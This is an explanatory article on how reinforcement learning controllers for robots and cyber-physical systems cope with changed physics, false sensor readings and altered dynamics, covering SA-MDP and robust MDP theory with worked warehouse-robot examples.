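# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to physical perturbations in robots and cyber-physical systems

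## What can change between training and use

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. Researchers have used this method to make four-legged robots cross rough ground and to fly drones faster than human racing champions. They have also applied it to cooling data centres and running power grids. Much of the learning happens in a simulator because real machines are slow, expensive and breakable.

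Robustness to physical perturbations is a trained controller's ability to keep doing its job when the physical world differs from the one in which it learned, for example because the furniture has moved, the floor is wet or a motor has worn. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, defines robustness in general as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in one's environment, and adds that designers pursue it with respect to specific uncertainties. A controller is therefore robust only to particular changes, and one that handles heavier loads within some range may not handle slippery floors.

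### The basic terms

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making. Sutton and Barto explain it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. A wheeled robot that carries crates through a warehouse can serve as an example.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including position, speed, the mass of the load, the charge in the battery, the grip of the tyres and the place of every pallet. The *observation* is what the sensors report, such as distances from a laser scanner and counts from the wheels. It nearly always contains less information than the state; for instance, no sensor on board measures the grip of the tyres. The *action* is the command sent to the wheel motors. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the current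 state and action determine the next state, usually written as a probability p(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state.

The *reward* is the score at each step, such as +1 for a delivered crate, −10 for a collision and a tiny deduction for the time that passes. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, here one delivery run. Later rewards often count for less, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return in the *nominal environment*, the unperturbed one that engineers design or train the policy for.

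A *physical perturbation* is any change in the environment's actual state or dynamics. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, including the robot's own motors, linkages and sensing hardware. A worn bearing in the robot's wheel is therefore a physical perturbation, just as a puddle on the floor is.

### One turn of the control loop

Suppose the robot rolls toward a rack at 1.5 metres per second, and the policy has learned to brake when the scanner shows half a metre of free floor. In the nominal environment, full braking slows the robot at 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 0.375 metres, which leaves 12.5 centimetres to spare. These numbers are illustrative and are used here to show the effect of each disturbance.

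A robot's surroundings may differ from those in training before it starts to move. For example, a pallet may stand where there was none in training. The scanner and tyres work as before, so any failure occurs because the policy never learned to handle the new layout. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) define this case narrowly as a single change, made at the start, that affects only the surroundings and produces an arrangement that could have arisen from the usual one. They also assume that the moved objects do not directly obstruct the agent, so any failure is due to the policy. *Scene perturbation* is a shorter name for this kind of change.

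Each turn begins with a measurement, which can be wrong even when nothing in the aisle has moved. If a scanner reads 5 centimetres too long, the robot brakes 5 centimetres late but still stops clear of the obstacle. If an attacker feeds the scanner's software a picture of an empty aisle, the robot does not brake at all.

Time passes between a sensor reading and the robot's response to the policy's command. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, trace delays to slow sensors and actuators, to safety checks between the chosen action and the motor, and to the time an action needs before its effect appears. If the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds late, the robot travels another 30 centimetres, so it needs 0.675 metres to stop and hits the rack.

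Worn motors that deliver half the braking force increase the stopping distance to 0.75 metres. A weak battery also increases it. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that motor torque scales with battery voltage and that simulators rarely model batteries.

In the last part of each turn, physical conditions determine how far the robot travels before it stops. If the load doubles the robot's total mass and the braking force stays the same, the stop again takes 0.75 metres. On a slick floor that allows a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, it takes 1.125 metres. If a forklift nudges the robot from behind and raises its speed to 2 metres per second, it takes 0.67 metres. The new state then becomes the start of the next turn.

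Halving the force has the same effect on the stop as doubling the mass, so the policy could not distinguish the two from this manoeuvre alone. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider this kind of uncertainty normal. Physical systems rarely have sensors for joint wear or build-up in pipes, so these changes appear to the controller as noise, slow drift, or differences in behaviour between machines of the same model.

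Surveys classify actuator faults differently. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of test tasks, treat disturbed actions as a separate category from disturbed observations and disturbed environments. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* groups actions and observations together as the parts that surround the decision. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, count a changed action as a change in the dynamics, because the same command now leads to a different next state. This last classification fits best with Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment, and it treats both worn motors and wet floors as changes in the dynamics.

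The more important distinction is between changes to the observation and all other changes. According to Schott and colleagues, a false observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision, while a change in the dynamics alters the next state, and therefore everything that follows, whatever the policy decides. For example, a falsified scan has no effect on a policy that ignores the scanner, but ice affects how a robot moves under any policy.

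### Two confusions of wording

The literature often blurs the line between changing the true state and changing what the agent observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study an adversary who falsifies the agent's observations and leaves the true state alone, yet they call these changes "state perturbations". Gu and colleagues call noise in the observed state an attack on "state". Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that they use state and observation interchangeably. Wang and Liu, however, use "state perturbation" to mean that objects have actually moved. With any of these papers, it helps to ask whether a person in the warehouse with good instruments would find anything changed apart from the robot's readings.

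"Robust reinforcement learning" has the same double meaning. In the later paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn readers not to confuse their problem with the older one in which the transition probabilities change. The two problems have separate formal models, the state-adversarial Markov decision process and the robust Markov decision process respectively, and a method built for one isn't guaranteed to work for the other.

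Sensor noise is the other source of confusion, because it has physical causes but enters through the agent's observations. The causes Aljalbout and colleagues name include heat, the rounding of measurements to discrete values, and interference from the surroundings. They stress that real noise depends on the situation and persists over time, while many simulators add independent random errors of fixed size. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose satellite positioning is off by some distance. The error does not change the car's state directly, but it can lead the policy to take an action that does, such as steering into a wall.

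Noise and an *observation attack* both change what the agent observes without changing the true state, but only the attack is designed to do harm. Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the two alike because safety calls for planning for the worst case. A policy that withstands every error up to a given size also withstands random errors up to that size. A policy that withstands random errors may still fail under attack, because random errors seldom hit the most harmful direction. Worst-case robustness up to a given size also doesn't guarantee robustness to larger errors, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that real sensors frequently get stuck at one value or drop out.

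A few cases are borderline. Schott and colleagues mention printed patches that make a vision system misread a road sign. The patch is a physical object, but it acts only through the camera and doesn't change the car's dynamics, so it belongs with the observation attacks.

### Intent and duration

Where a change enters and whether anyone intended it are separate matters. Almost every entry point has an innocent version and a hostile one.

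| Where the change enters | By accident | On purpose | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial arrangement | A worker leaves a pallet in the aisle | Someone picks the spot where the policy does worst | Fixed at the start of a run |
| Outside force | A forklift brushes the robot | Someone shoves it | A moment |
| Mass or friction | Heavier crates, a wet floor | Someone pours oil | A run, a shift, or for good |
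| Actuators | A motor wears | An intruder alters motor commands | Until repair or discovery |
| Timing | The wireless network is busy | An intruder floods the network | Comes and goes |
| Observation | Noise, a stuck sensor | An intruder falsifies readings | One reading or all of them |

Whether a change is accidental or deliberate affects how likely it is to cause trouble. Accidental changes come from some distribution, even if it is poorly known, so testing on many random variations gives a fair idea of how often they will cause problems. An attacker will look for a harmful variation, which random tests may miss. Engineers sometimes plan for natural disturbances as if an opponent had chosen them, as in robust control, an older branch of control theory. This protects against surprises within the planned range but usually makes the controller cautious.

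How long a change lasts determines whether the policy has time to adjust. A shove ends before the policy can learn much from it. A heavier load lasts for the whole run, so a policy with some memory of its recent commands and their results could in principle detect that the robot is responding more slowly. Wear builds up over months, and a policy that was adequate in spring may not be in autumn. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes several changes of this kind for simulated tests: friction on a track that rises with time, a leg motor that occasionally fails to respond, and a payload whose centre of gravity varies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built a cyclic version, in which a parameter shifts gradually in one direction from episode to episode until it reaches a limit and then resets, as when a machine degrades and a technician repairs it. They note that an algorithm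 has a chance to adapt when change is slow and consistent. There is no such trend to follow when the changes are drawn anew for each episode.

### The sim-to-real gap

A policy can face changed conditions as soon as it is deployed, before anything has worn or moved. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a simulator and the physical system the policy will run on. Aljalbout and colleagues, who call it the reality gap, describe it as a large number of smaller gaps. Simulators treat metal frames as perfectly rigid, reduce contact between surfaces to a few points, and assume that motors respond instantly and messages arrive without delay. Even a simulator with the right equations may use the wrong parameter values, since friction and inertia are hard to measure and change over time. Training can add to the problem because a policy may earn its high return by exploiting the simulator's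 errors.

This differs from the *performance gap*, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. No simulator will ever match the world exactly, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the remaining differences. A small performance gap does not guarantee a high return on the real robot, which is what matters. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station may have no performance gap at all.

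When a policy is trained in a simulated warehouse, the real warehouse is in effect a perturbed version of the simulation, with friction, mass, delay and noise all changed at once. Research on robustness and research on transfer to real machines therefore share many methods.

### Robots and plants

A *cyber-physical system* is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. Robots fit this definition, but researchers mostly use the term for infrastructure and industrial systems, such as power grids and cooling plants. The two settings have much in common, including feedback. The controller measures the result of its last action before choosing the next, so it can correct for disturbances that nobody predicted, and a single bad step need not ruin a run. *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, lists these benefits alongside the drawbacks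 that feedback can make a system unstable and feeds measurement noise into it. For example, a robot that corrects too hard in response to a late reading will weave from side to side.

Robots and cyber-physical systems both have inertia. A loaded robot takes time to stop and a warm building takes time to cool, so the effects of a controller's mistake continue after it is made. Some effects are permanent. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that almost all physical systems can destroy or degrade themselves and their surroundings under bad control. An average over many runs can hide this risk, because a fall that breaks the robot ends the series of runs.

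Robots differ from buildings and industrial plants mainly in how often they need commands and how many there are to learn from. A robot may need a new command every few milliseconds, a building's control system every few minutes, and some industrial processes every few hours. Experience therefore accumulates slowly in a plant, and often there is only one plant. A robot's work tends to be divided into episodes with a fresh start, whereas Sutton and Barto give process control as their example of a task that continues without end. In their bioreactor example, the agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates for a vat in which bacteria make useful chemicals, and conventional controllers do the heating and stirring. A perturbation therefore disrupts the process only if neither the agent nor these controllers correct for it. Robots are more exposed to contact, clutter and uneven ground, while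 plants are more exposed to slow fouling, failing sensors and, where the readings travel over a network, people who falsify them.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can prove that a policy's return stays above some level for every environment in a stated set, but they need measurements to determine whether a particular warehouse belongs to that set. In simulation, they can vary friction a thousand times while holding everything else fixed, so simulation is well suited to finding out which training methods help and why. One such method is domain randomization, which trains a policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Benchmarks compare methods on the same tests, but the ranking depends on which perturbations and which score the benchmark's designers chose. Researchers can also rearrange objects to test whether a policy has learned a task or only a layout.

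Tests on physical robots include unmodeled friction, lag and wear, but time and breakage limit how many conditions can be tested. For a power grid or chemical plant, a simulation can show how a controller responds to faults that operators would not cause deliberately in the real system. Owners care most about whether the controller copes with conditions in their own plant. Running it there tests this directly, but a few months of operation may include no severe disturbances.

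## Theory: changing the world and changing what the agent sees

A proof of robustness covers only the changes that its model allows, so theorists begin by deciding which part of the control loop may change and by how much. In one standard model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), an opponent alters what the agent observes, while in the other, the robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), it alters the dynamics. The opponent may be a real person or may represent the worst accident that the model allows.

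### Who moves when

Zhang and colleagues (2020) build the SA-MDP by giving each true state s in an ordinary decision process a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the agent instead. For a range sensor, B(s) might hold all readings within 5 centimetres of the truth. The attacker uses a rule ν to pick a state from B(s), the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the next state follows from the true s by the usual rule p(s′ | s, a).

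In the robust MDP the agent observes s correctly. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, writes the problem as

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ),

where 𝒫 is the uncertainty set and R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P. The agent wants the policy that does best when the dynamics are as bad for it as the set allows.

| Within one step | SA-MDP | Robust MDP |
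|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The attacker replaces s with a false state from B(s) | The agent observes s |
| The decision | The agent acts on the false state | The agent acts on s |
| After the decision | The next state follows from s and the action by the normal dynamics | The next state follows from s and the action by the worst dynamics in the set |

In both models, the agent commits to a policy first, and the opponent then responds with full knowledge of it. The models differ in the order of events within each step. An observation attacker acts before the agent decides, so any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. In the robust MDP, the agent decides before the perturbation, as Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Tension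 between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. The agent can therefore read the state correctly, choose a sensible action and still get a bad outcome.

### A robot at a fork

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches one fork after another. At each fork, either the left or the right aisle is clear, with equal probability and independent of earlier forks. The robot earns 1 for taking the clear aisle and 0 for taking the blocked one. At a discount factor of 0.9, choosing the clear aisle every time is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

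A policy that follows its camera image gets this return of 10 in the nominal environment. An attacker who can swap left and right in the image can make it choose the blocked aisle at every fork, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability is right half the time and gets a return of 5 with or without the attacker, because its choice doesn't depend on the image.

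If the camera is unperturbed but a worn wheel sends the robot the wrong way on up to 20 per cent of its turns, at the same rate in both directions, the trusting policy is still right at least 80 per cent of the time. It is therefore worth 8. Flipping a coin is still right half the time, so it is still worth 5.

| Policy | Nominal environment | Attacker may swap the picture | Worn wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
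| Trust the picture | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Follow the picture three times in four | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Flip a coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each shift in the robot's policy from trusting its images toward flipping a coin raises its return when an attacker falsifies those images but lowers its return when its wheel is worn.

### The theorems about false observations

Judging a given policy turns out to be the easy part. If both the policy and the attacker's rule are known, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that the two merge into a single policy, whose value the ordinary equations give. If only the policy is known, its value under the worst attacker satisfies

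Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Here ŝ is the false state, and Ṽ(s) is the agent's expected return from s under attack. Ṽ can be computed by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. This converges because each pass shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size.

The attacker also faces an ordinary decision process. Its action is the choice of what to show the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this fact to train attackers by reinforcement learning. Earlier attacks had made simulated running robots stop, but the learned attacker made them run the wrong way and collect a large negative return.

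Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is at least as good as any randomised one. The 2020 paper proves that this can fail in an SA-MDP, and the fork is an example. Only four deterministic policies depend on the current picture alone. Trusting the picture is worth 0 under attack, and so is always doing the opposite, because the attacker can then show the true picture. "Always left" is worth 5.5 if the left aisle is clear at the first fork (1 there plus an expected 4.5 from later forks) and 4.5 if the right aisle is clear. "Always right" has these values reversed. The coin flip is worth 5 in both states, and no deterministic policy matches it in both.

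A further theorem states that an optimal Markov policy may not exist. A Markov policy uses only the current observation, and an optimal one is at least as good as every alternative in every state. At the fork, an optimal policy would have to be worth at least 5.5 in both states, to match "always left" in one and "always right" in the other. But an attacker could show the same picture every time. The robot would then choose without any information, and its return would average 5 over the two starting states, so no policy can reach 5.5 in both.

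Zhang and colleagues' counterexample has three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The policy that is best without an attack earns 100 from every state, but it earns 0 under attack, while choosing actions at random still earns 50. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. Raising the value of the third state requires a different action there, and the attacker can then trigger that action in the other two states by making the agent observe the third.

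How much this matters depends on what the policy is required to do. If the robot only needs a good average over its starting states, every policy that ignores the picture is equally good under attack, and the difficulty at the fork disappears. The problem can also arise without false observations. Grand-Clément gives a robust MDP in which one unknown number governs the transitions out of two states, and no policy is best for every way of starting.

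In a later version of the SA-MDP, Li and colleagues restrict the attacker to false observations that call for the same best action as the true state. An optimal robust policy then exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy. They argue that this covers most practical tasks. The fork doesn't meet this restriction, because swapping the picture reverses the right choice. The restriction is also unrealistic for a braking robot near the distance at which it should start to brake, because even ordinary sensor error there can change the best action.

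Even when a policy could be both robust and high-performing, training may not find it. Li and colleagues compared standard training with training against the strongest attacker on four simulated robots. Training against the attacker cut the return without an attack by 32 to 72 per cent. On the four-legged "Ant" it fell from 5,381 to 1,709, while the return under the worst attack rose from −3,107 to 1,648. They argue that a strong attacker creates many mediocre policies that no small change improves, and that training gets stuck at one of them because it proceeds by small improvements. Their method, which varies the attacker's strength during training, did better than training against the attacker at full strength.

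### Why smoothness helps against false observations

Another of the 2020 theorems bounds what an attacker can take away. It uses the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is the largest distance between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in any false state that the attacker may show in its place, then in every state

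V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max.

V is the value without an attacker, and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. False observations that barely change the policy's actions have little effect on its return.

We can check the bound on the fork example. A policy that follows the picture with probability p ≥ 1/2 has D = 2p − 1. Its return falls from 10p to 10(1 − p), a loss of exactly 10D. With γ = 0.9 the theorem's constant is 182, so the bound holds but is about eighteen times the actual loss. Since the robot can never lose more than 10, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.055. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.005. The theorem is more useful as a reason to keep D small than as an estimate of the loss.

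*Smoothness regularisation* applies this by adding a penalty to the training objective. At each state the robot visits, the program searches B(s) for the false observation that would change the policy's action most, and training then reduces that change. For a policy that outputs a motor command plus random variation of fixed size, the penalty amounts to the squared difference between the commands for the true and false observations, before the variation is added. For a policy that picks from a short list of actions, the penalty applies when a false observation could make another action rank highest. The slope of the penalty is zero at the true state, so a simple uphill search starting there would never leave it. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper limit on how much the network's output can change.

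In simulation, standard training gave Hopper, a one-legged robot, a return of 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. Training with the penalty and the noisy search raised these returns to 3,523 and 1,403. On Humanoid, a two-legged figure with 376 numbers in its state, the standard policy's return fell from 5,271 to 884 under attack, while the smoothed policy's fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. Simply attacking the agent during half of its training steps gave Hopper a return of 174, even without an attack at test time. In the video game Pong, changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range lowered the standard agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21 but had no effect on the smoothed agent's score.

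In the Pong games tested, the calculated limits proved that no allowed attack could have changed any action, which guarantees the score. In RoadRunner, a busier game, the same proof covered only 47.5 per cent of actions. The paper called a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks because the consequences of a changed action are hard to trace. That view is now dated, since *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) obtains performance guarantees for policies that add random noise to their own input. The noise spreads each reading over a range, so a small false shift in the reading changes the distribution of inputs only slightly.

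The smoothness penalty addresses one of two weaknesses, which is that a neural network may react wildly to a tiny change in its input. A policy can also be fragile without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a policy stored as a table of actions, in a grid of squares with a goal and some traps. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one square repeatedly made it walk into a trap. The fork has the same weakness. Its two pictures call for opposite actions, so a policy can respond to both in the same way only by ignoring the information they carry.

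### Why smoothness guarantees nothing against changed dynamics

The proof of the bound treats the attacked agent as a second policy that does in state s what the original would do in the false state. It then compares the two policies in the same environment, so the comparison no longer applies once the dynamics change. For example, a policy that takes the same action whatever it observes has D = 0, and false readings do not affect its performance, but it may fail completely if a change in the dynamics stops that action from working.

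A robot that balances on two wheels makes this concrete. Suppose its lean grows by 20 per cent per step if nothing corrects it, and the policy corrects by k times the lean it observes. With motor strength g, where g = 1 is nominal,

next lean = (1.2 − gk) × present lean.

The number k measures how strongly the policy responds to its sensor, so a small k means a smooth policy. In the nominal environment, a smooth policy with k = 0.3 multiplies the robot's lean by 0.9 at each step, so the lean shrinks. If the motor loses half its strength, the factor rises to 1.05 and the robot falls over. A more responsive policy with k = 1 has a factor of 0.2 with the healthy motor and 0.7 with the weak one, so the robot stays up in both cases. With a motor twice as strong as normal, the smooth policy does better. Its factor is 0.6, while the responsive policy's is −0.8, which makes the robot sway from side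 to side before settling. Smoothness can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the dynamics change.

Changed dynamics lead to a different next state, and the harm depends on how much less that state is worth than the expected one. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) therefore smooths the critic, the part of the learning program that estimates how much return a state or action will bring. If value changes only gradually between neighbouring states, landing in a neighbouring state loses little return. A direct approach is to plan for the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set. Methods without a guarantee may still work in practice, so researchers have tested RADIAL, an observation defence, on rearranged kitchens and benchmarked others under several kinds of shift.

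### The rest of the run

A single false picture at the fork loses the agent at most one reward, because nothing carries over. The balancing robot's state does carry over. If its sensor reads one degree too high for one step, the smooth policy overcorrects by 0.3 degrees and the brisk one by a full degree. After that, the readings are true and the dynamics normal, but the robot still has to recover from the lean its mistake produced. The smooth policy removes a tenth of the lean per step, and the brisk one removes four fifths.

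Like a brief false reading, a shove ends at once but leaves the robot with a lean to correct. A shove can cause a larger lean, because a false reading can only lead to an action that the policy would take in some other state, whereas a shove can put the robot in a position that none of its own actions would have reached.

A weak motor has a more lasting effect, because it alters the result of every later correction. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) distinguishes between noise that enters the feedback loop from outside, such as a gust or a bump, and a mistaken model of the machine, which sits inside the loop. With the weak motor, the smooth policy multiplies every disturbance by 1.05 per step, including ones too small to notice. Training against stronger gusts does not necessarily prepare a controller for this, which the paper calls counterintuitive. It proposes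 randomly changing the controller's commands during training instead.

Scene perturbations change only the state in which a run starts. In an ordinary decision process, there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a robot that observes where everything stands does not have to perform worse in the old layout to perform well in the new one. But Grand-Clément notes that a policy can be optimal for a given set of starting states and still act badly in states never reached from them. A robot trained in one layout may have such a policy, and more varied training could improve it.

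### Hard cases

*Persistent sensor bias* may come from a bent bracket and last for months, but like other sensor errors it counts as a false observation. Its persistence still matters, because a constant error of one degree makes the smooth balancing policy settle at a lean of three degrees and the brisk one at 1.25 degrees, both in the opposite direction to the error. The smooth policy reacts less at each step but also removes the resulting lean more slowly. The theorem implies that the loss vanishes as the policy's reaction to false readings goes to zero, but not that the smoother of two policies loses less.

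An agent can also learn about a perturbation that persists. Suppose the wires from the robot's camera are either correct or permanently crossed, and the robot finds out after each fork whether it chose well. It can choose at random at the first fork, learn from the result whether the wires are crossed, and choose correctly at the remaining nine. Its expected score is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Without memory, no policy can guarantee an expected score above 5. If an attacker could decide at every fork whether to cross the wires, even a robot with memory could guarantee no more than 5.

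Recent theory makes this difference explicit. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) measures a policy's tolerance to fixed errors separately from its tolerance to errors that may vary with the history of the run. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) uses "stickiness" to describe when nature must settle on its choice, and treats the order of play as a separate assumption. A guarantee against errors that vary freely also covers a constant bias, but it may require a more cautious policy than the constant bias alone would.

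When the attacker's rule stays fixed, the agent faces a partially observable decision process, in which past observations help reveal the true state. Zhang and colleagues found that policies with memory can be more robust for this reason. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that memory can help even when the attacker also plans ahead, because the agent can detect patterns in what it is shown. Real motion has such patterns. For example, a robot that was in the north aisle a second ago cannot be in the south aisle now, even if its sensors place it there.

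Venkatesh and colleagues studied a defence against false readings that uses this kind of reasoning. The agent keeps a list of all true states that fit its history. After each reading it removes the states that could not have produced it, and after each action it works out where the remaining ones could lead. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the list. On two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from applying this rule when choosing actions, and little from using worst-case values during training. In the grid task with separate squares, the rule was too cautious when no attacker was present. It also relies on knowing the dynamics, so a physical change can make it fail. If a worn wheel takes the robot somewhere that is impossible under the model, the true state drops off the list.

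False readings that lead to physical harm are easy to mistake for physical perturbations if they are classified by outcome. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that hits a pedestrian because an attacker has removed the pedestrian from its camera image. This changes the meaning of the image, so it falls outside the small errors that smoothness is designed for. The car would still have stopped if its policy had braked. If the brakes had failed instead, the car would have hit the pedestrian even with a correct image and a correct decision.

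*Altered actuator commands* are harder to distinguish from altered observations, since in both cases the machine does something other than what the true state calls for, but the fork example shows the difference. An intruder who controls what the coin-flipping robot sees cannot make it earn less than 5. An intruder who sees each turn and can reverse it will reverse only the correct ones, so every policy earns 0. Even if only 20 per cent of turns can be reversed, an intruder does more harm than wear. The worn wheel reverses good and bad turns alike, so the coin flip still earns 5, while an intruder who reverses a fifth of the good turns and leaves the bad ones alone reduces this to 4.

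*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) studies two versions of this problem, both of which count as changed dynamics. In one, an opponent's action has some probability of replacing the agent's, which resembles a sudden push. In the other, the opponent adds a perturbation to every action, which resembles a constant force.

An agent can also detect *lasting changes in the dynamics*. Grand-Clément describes a process with two actions, one of which leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the process returns to the start. The agent does not know which action is which, but each action always leads to the same state. In the worst case, the best a policy without memory can do is choose at random every time, which gives a return of about 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once, then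 uses the remembered result to pick the good action every time after that, gets about 4.29.

The advantage of memory depends on what the uncertainty set contains. If the set also includes the case where each action leads to the good state half the time, the agent has nothing to learn in that case, and memory doesn't improve worst-case performance. A robust policy with memory is most useful when the possible changes are distinct and each has effects the agent can clearly observe.

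*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) distinguishes robust methods from adaptive ones, which may change the policy's parameters when the environment changes. A network with memory falls between the two because its behaviour adjusts while its parameters stay fixed. Schott and colleagues note that such recurrent networks can limit the effect of a single false reading and detect a change in the dynamics.

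An agent may be unable to tell whether a perturbation has changed the world or only what the agent sees. If its camera wires are permanently crossed, the robot at the fork picks the aisle that looks clear and finds it blocked. If a wheel reverses every turn instead, the robot has the same experience, provided it learns only whether it got through. Doing the opposite of what the picture suggests works in both cases, so the robot can recover without a diagnosis, although a mechanic would need one to repair it.

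## Theory: planning for the worst dynamics

Solving a robust MDP means finding the policy with the highest return under the worst dynamics in the uncertainty set 𝒫. Doing this directly would require comparing every policy under every set of dynamics in 𝒫. If 𝒫 has a suitable structure, the problem splits into a small game at each state between the agent and an opponent, called nature, that chooses the dynamics.

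### Robust value iteration

The *robust Bellman equation* describes these contests. In its simplest form it reads

V(s) = max over a of ( min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] ).

𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state probability distributions when the agent takes action a in state s. The square bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For each action, the inner minimum is the smallest average of this quantity over the distributions in 𝒫(s, a), and the agent takes the action for which this minimum is largest. Without the inner minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

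*Robust value iteration* solves this equation like the one for false observations, by repeatedly applying the right-hand side to an initial guess for V. Each round again multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Suppose a walking robot can choose between two gaits at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. The fast gait earns a reward of 2 per step and the slow gait earns 1. If the robot falls, it keeps the reward for that step but earns nothing afterward. If it always uses a gait that earns r per step, and falls with probability q on each step, its expected discounted reward is r / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

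| Gait | Reward per step | Fall rate per step | Worth at the lowest rate | Worth at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| Slow | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 9.2 | 6.9 |

A fallen robot is worth 0 and a standing one more than 0, so the worst case is always the highest fall rate. The equation for the standing robot becomes V = max(2 + 0.63V, 1 + 0.855V), where 0.63 is 0.9 × 0.70 and 0.855 is 0.9 × 0.95. Starting from V = 0, the rounds go as follows.

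| Round | Fast | Slow | New V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 4.87 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Limit | 6.34 | 6.90 | 6.90 |

For the first four rounds the fast gait looks better, because each round adds only one more step of the future, so at first the robot loses little by falling. From the fifth round on, the slow gait is ahead. The general bound guarantees an error below 0.1 after 41 rounds, but this example needs only 25. Grand-Clément shows that if the calculation stops early and the values are off by ε, the resulting policy can have a worst-case value up to 2εγ/(1 − γ) below the best achievable, which is 18ε at this discount factor.

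### How much depends on the size of the set

The robust choice is the slow gait. It does 4.6 worse than the fast gait at the lowest fall rates and 1.5 better at the highest. The fast gait would have the better worst case, and so become the robust choice, if the upper bound on its fall rate were below about 0.21 instead of 0.30, or if the slow gait's upper bound were above about 0.094 instead of 0.05.

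The theory assumes these bounds are known. Someone has to estimate them from walking trials or judgement, and the decision in this example depends entirely on them. A planner who maximised the average return would need to know how likely each rate is. If the lowest and highest rates were equally likely, the fast gait would average 9.6 and the slow one 8.0. The slow gait would have the higher average only if the highest rates were more than about 76 per cent likely.

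### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst-case dynamics for each state separately. This is valid if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that any allowed dynamics for one state can occur with any allowed dynamics for another. The name comes from the rectangle, in which every allowed x can be paired with every allowed y.

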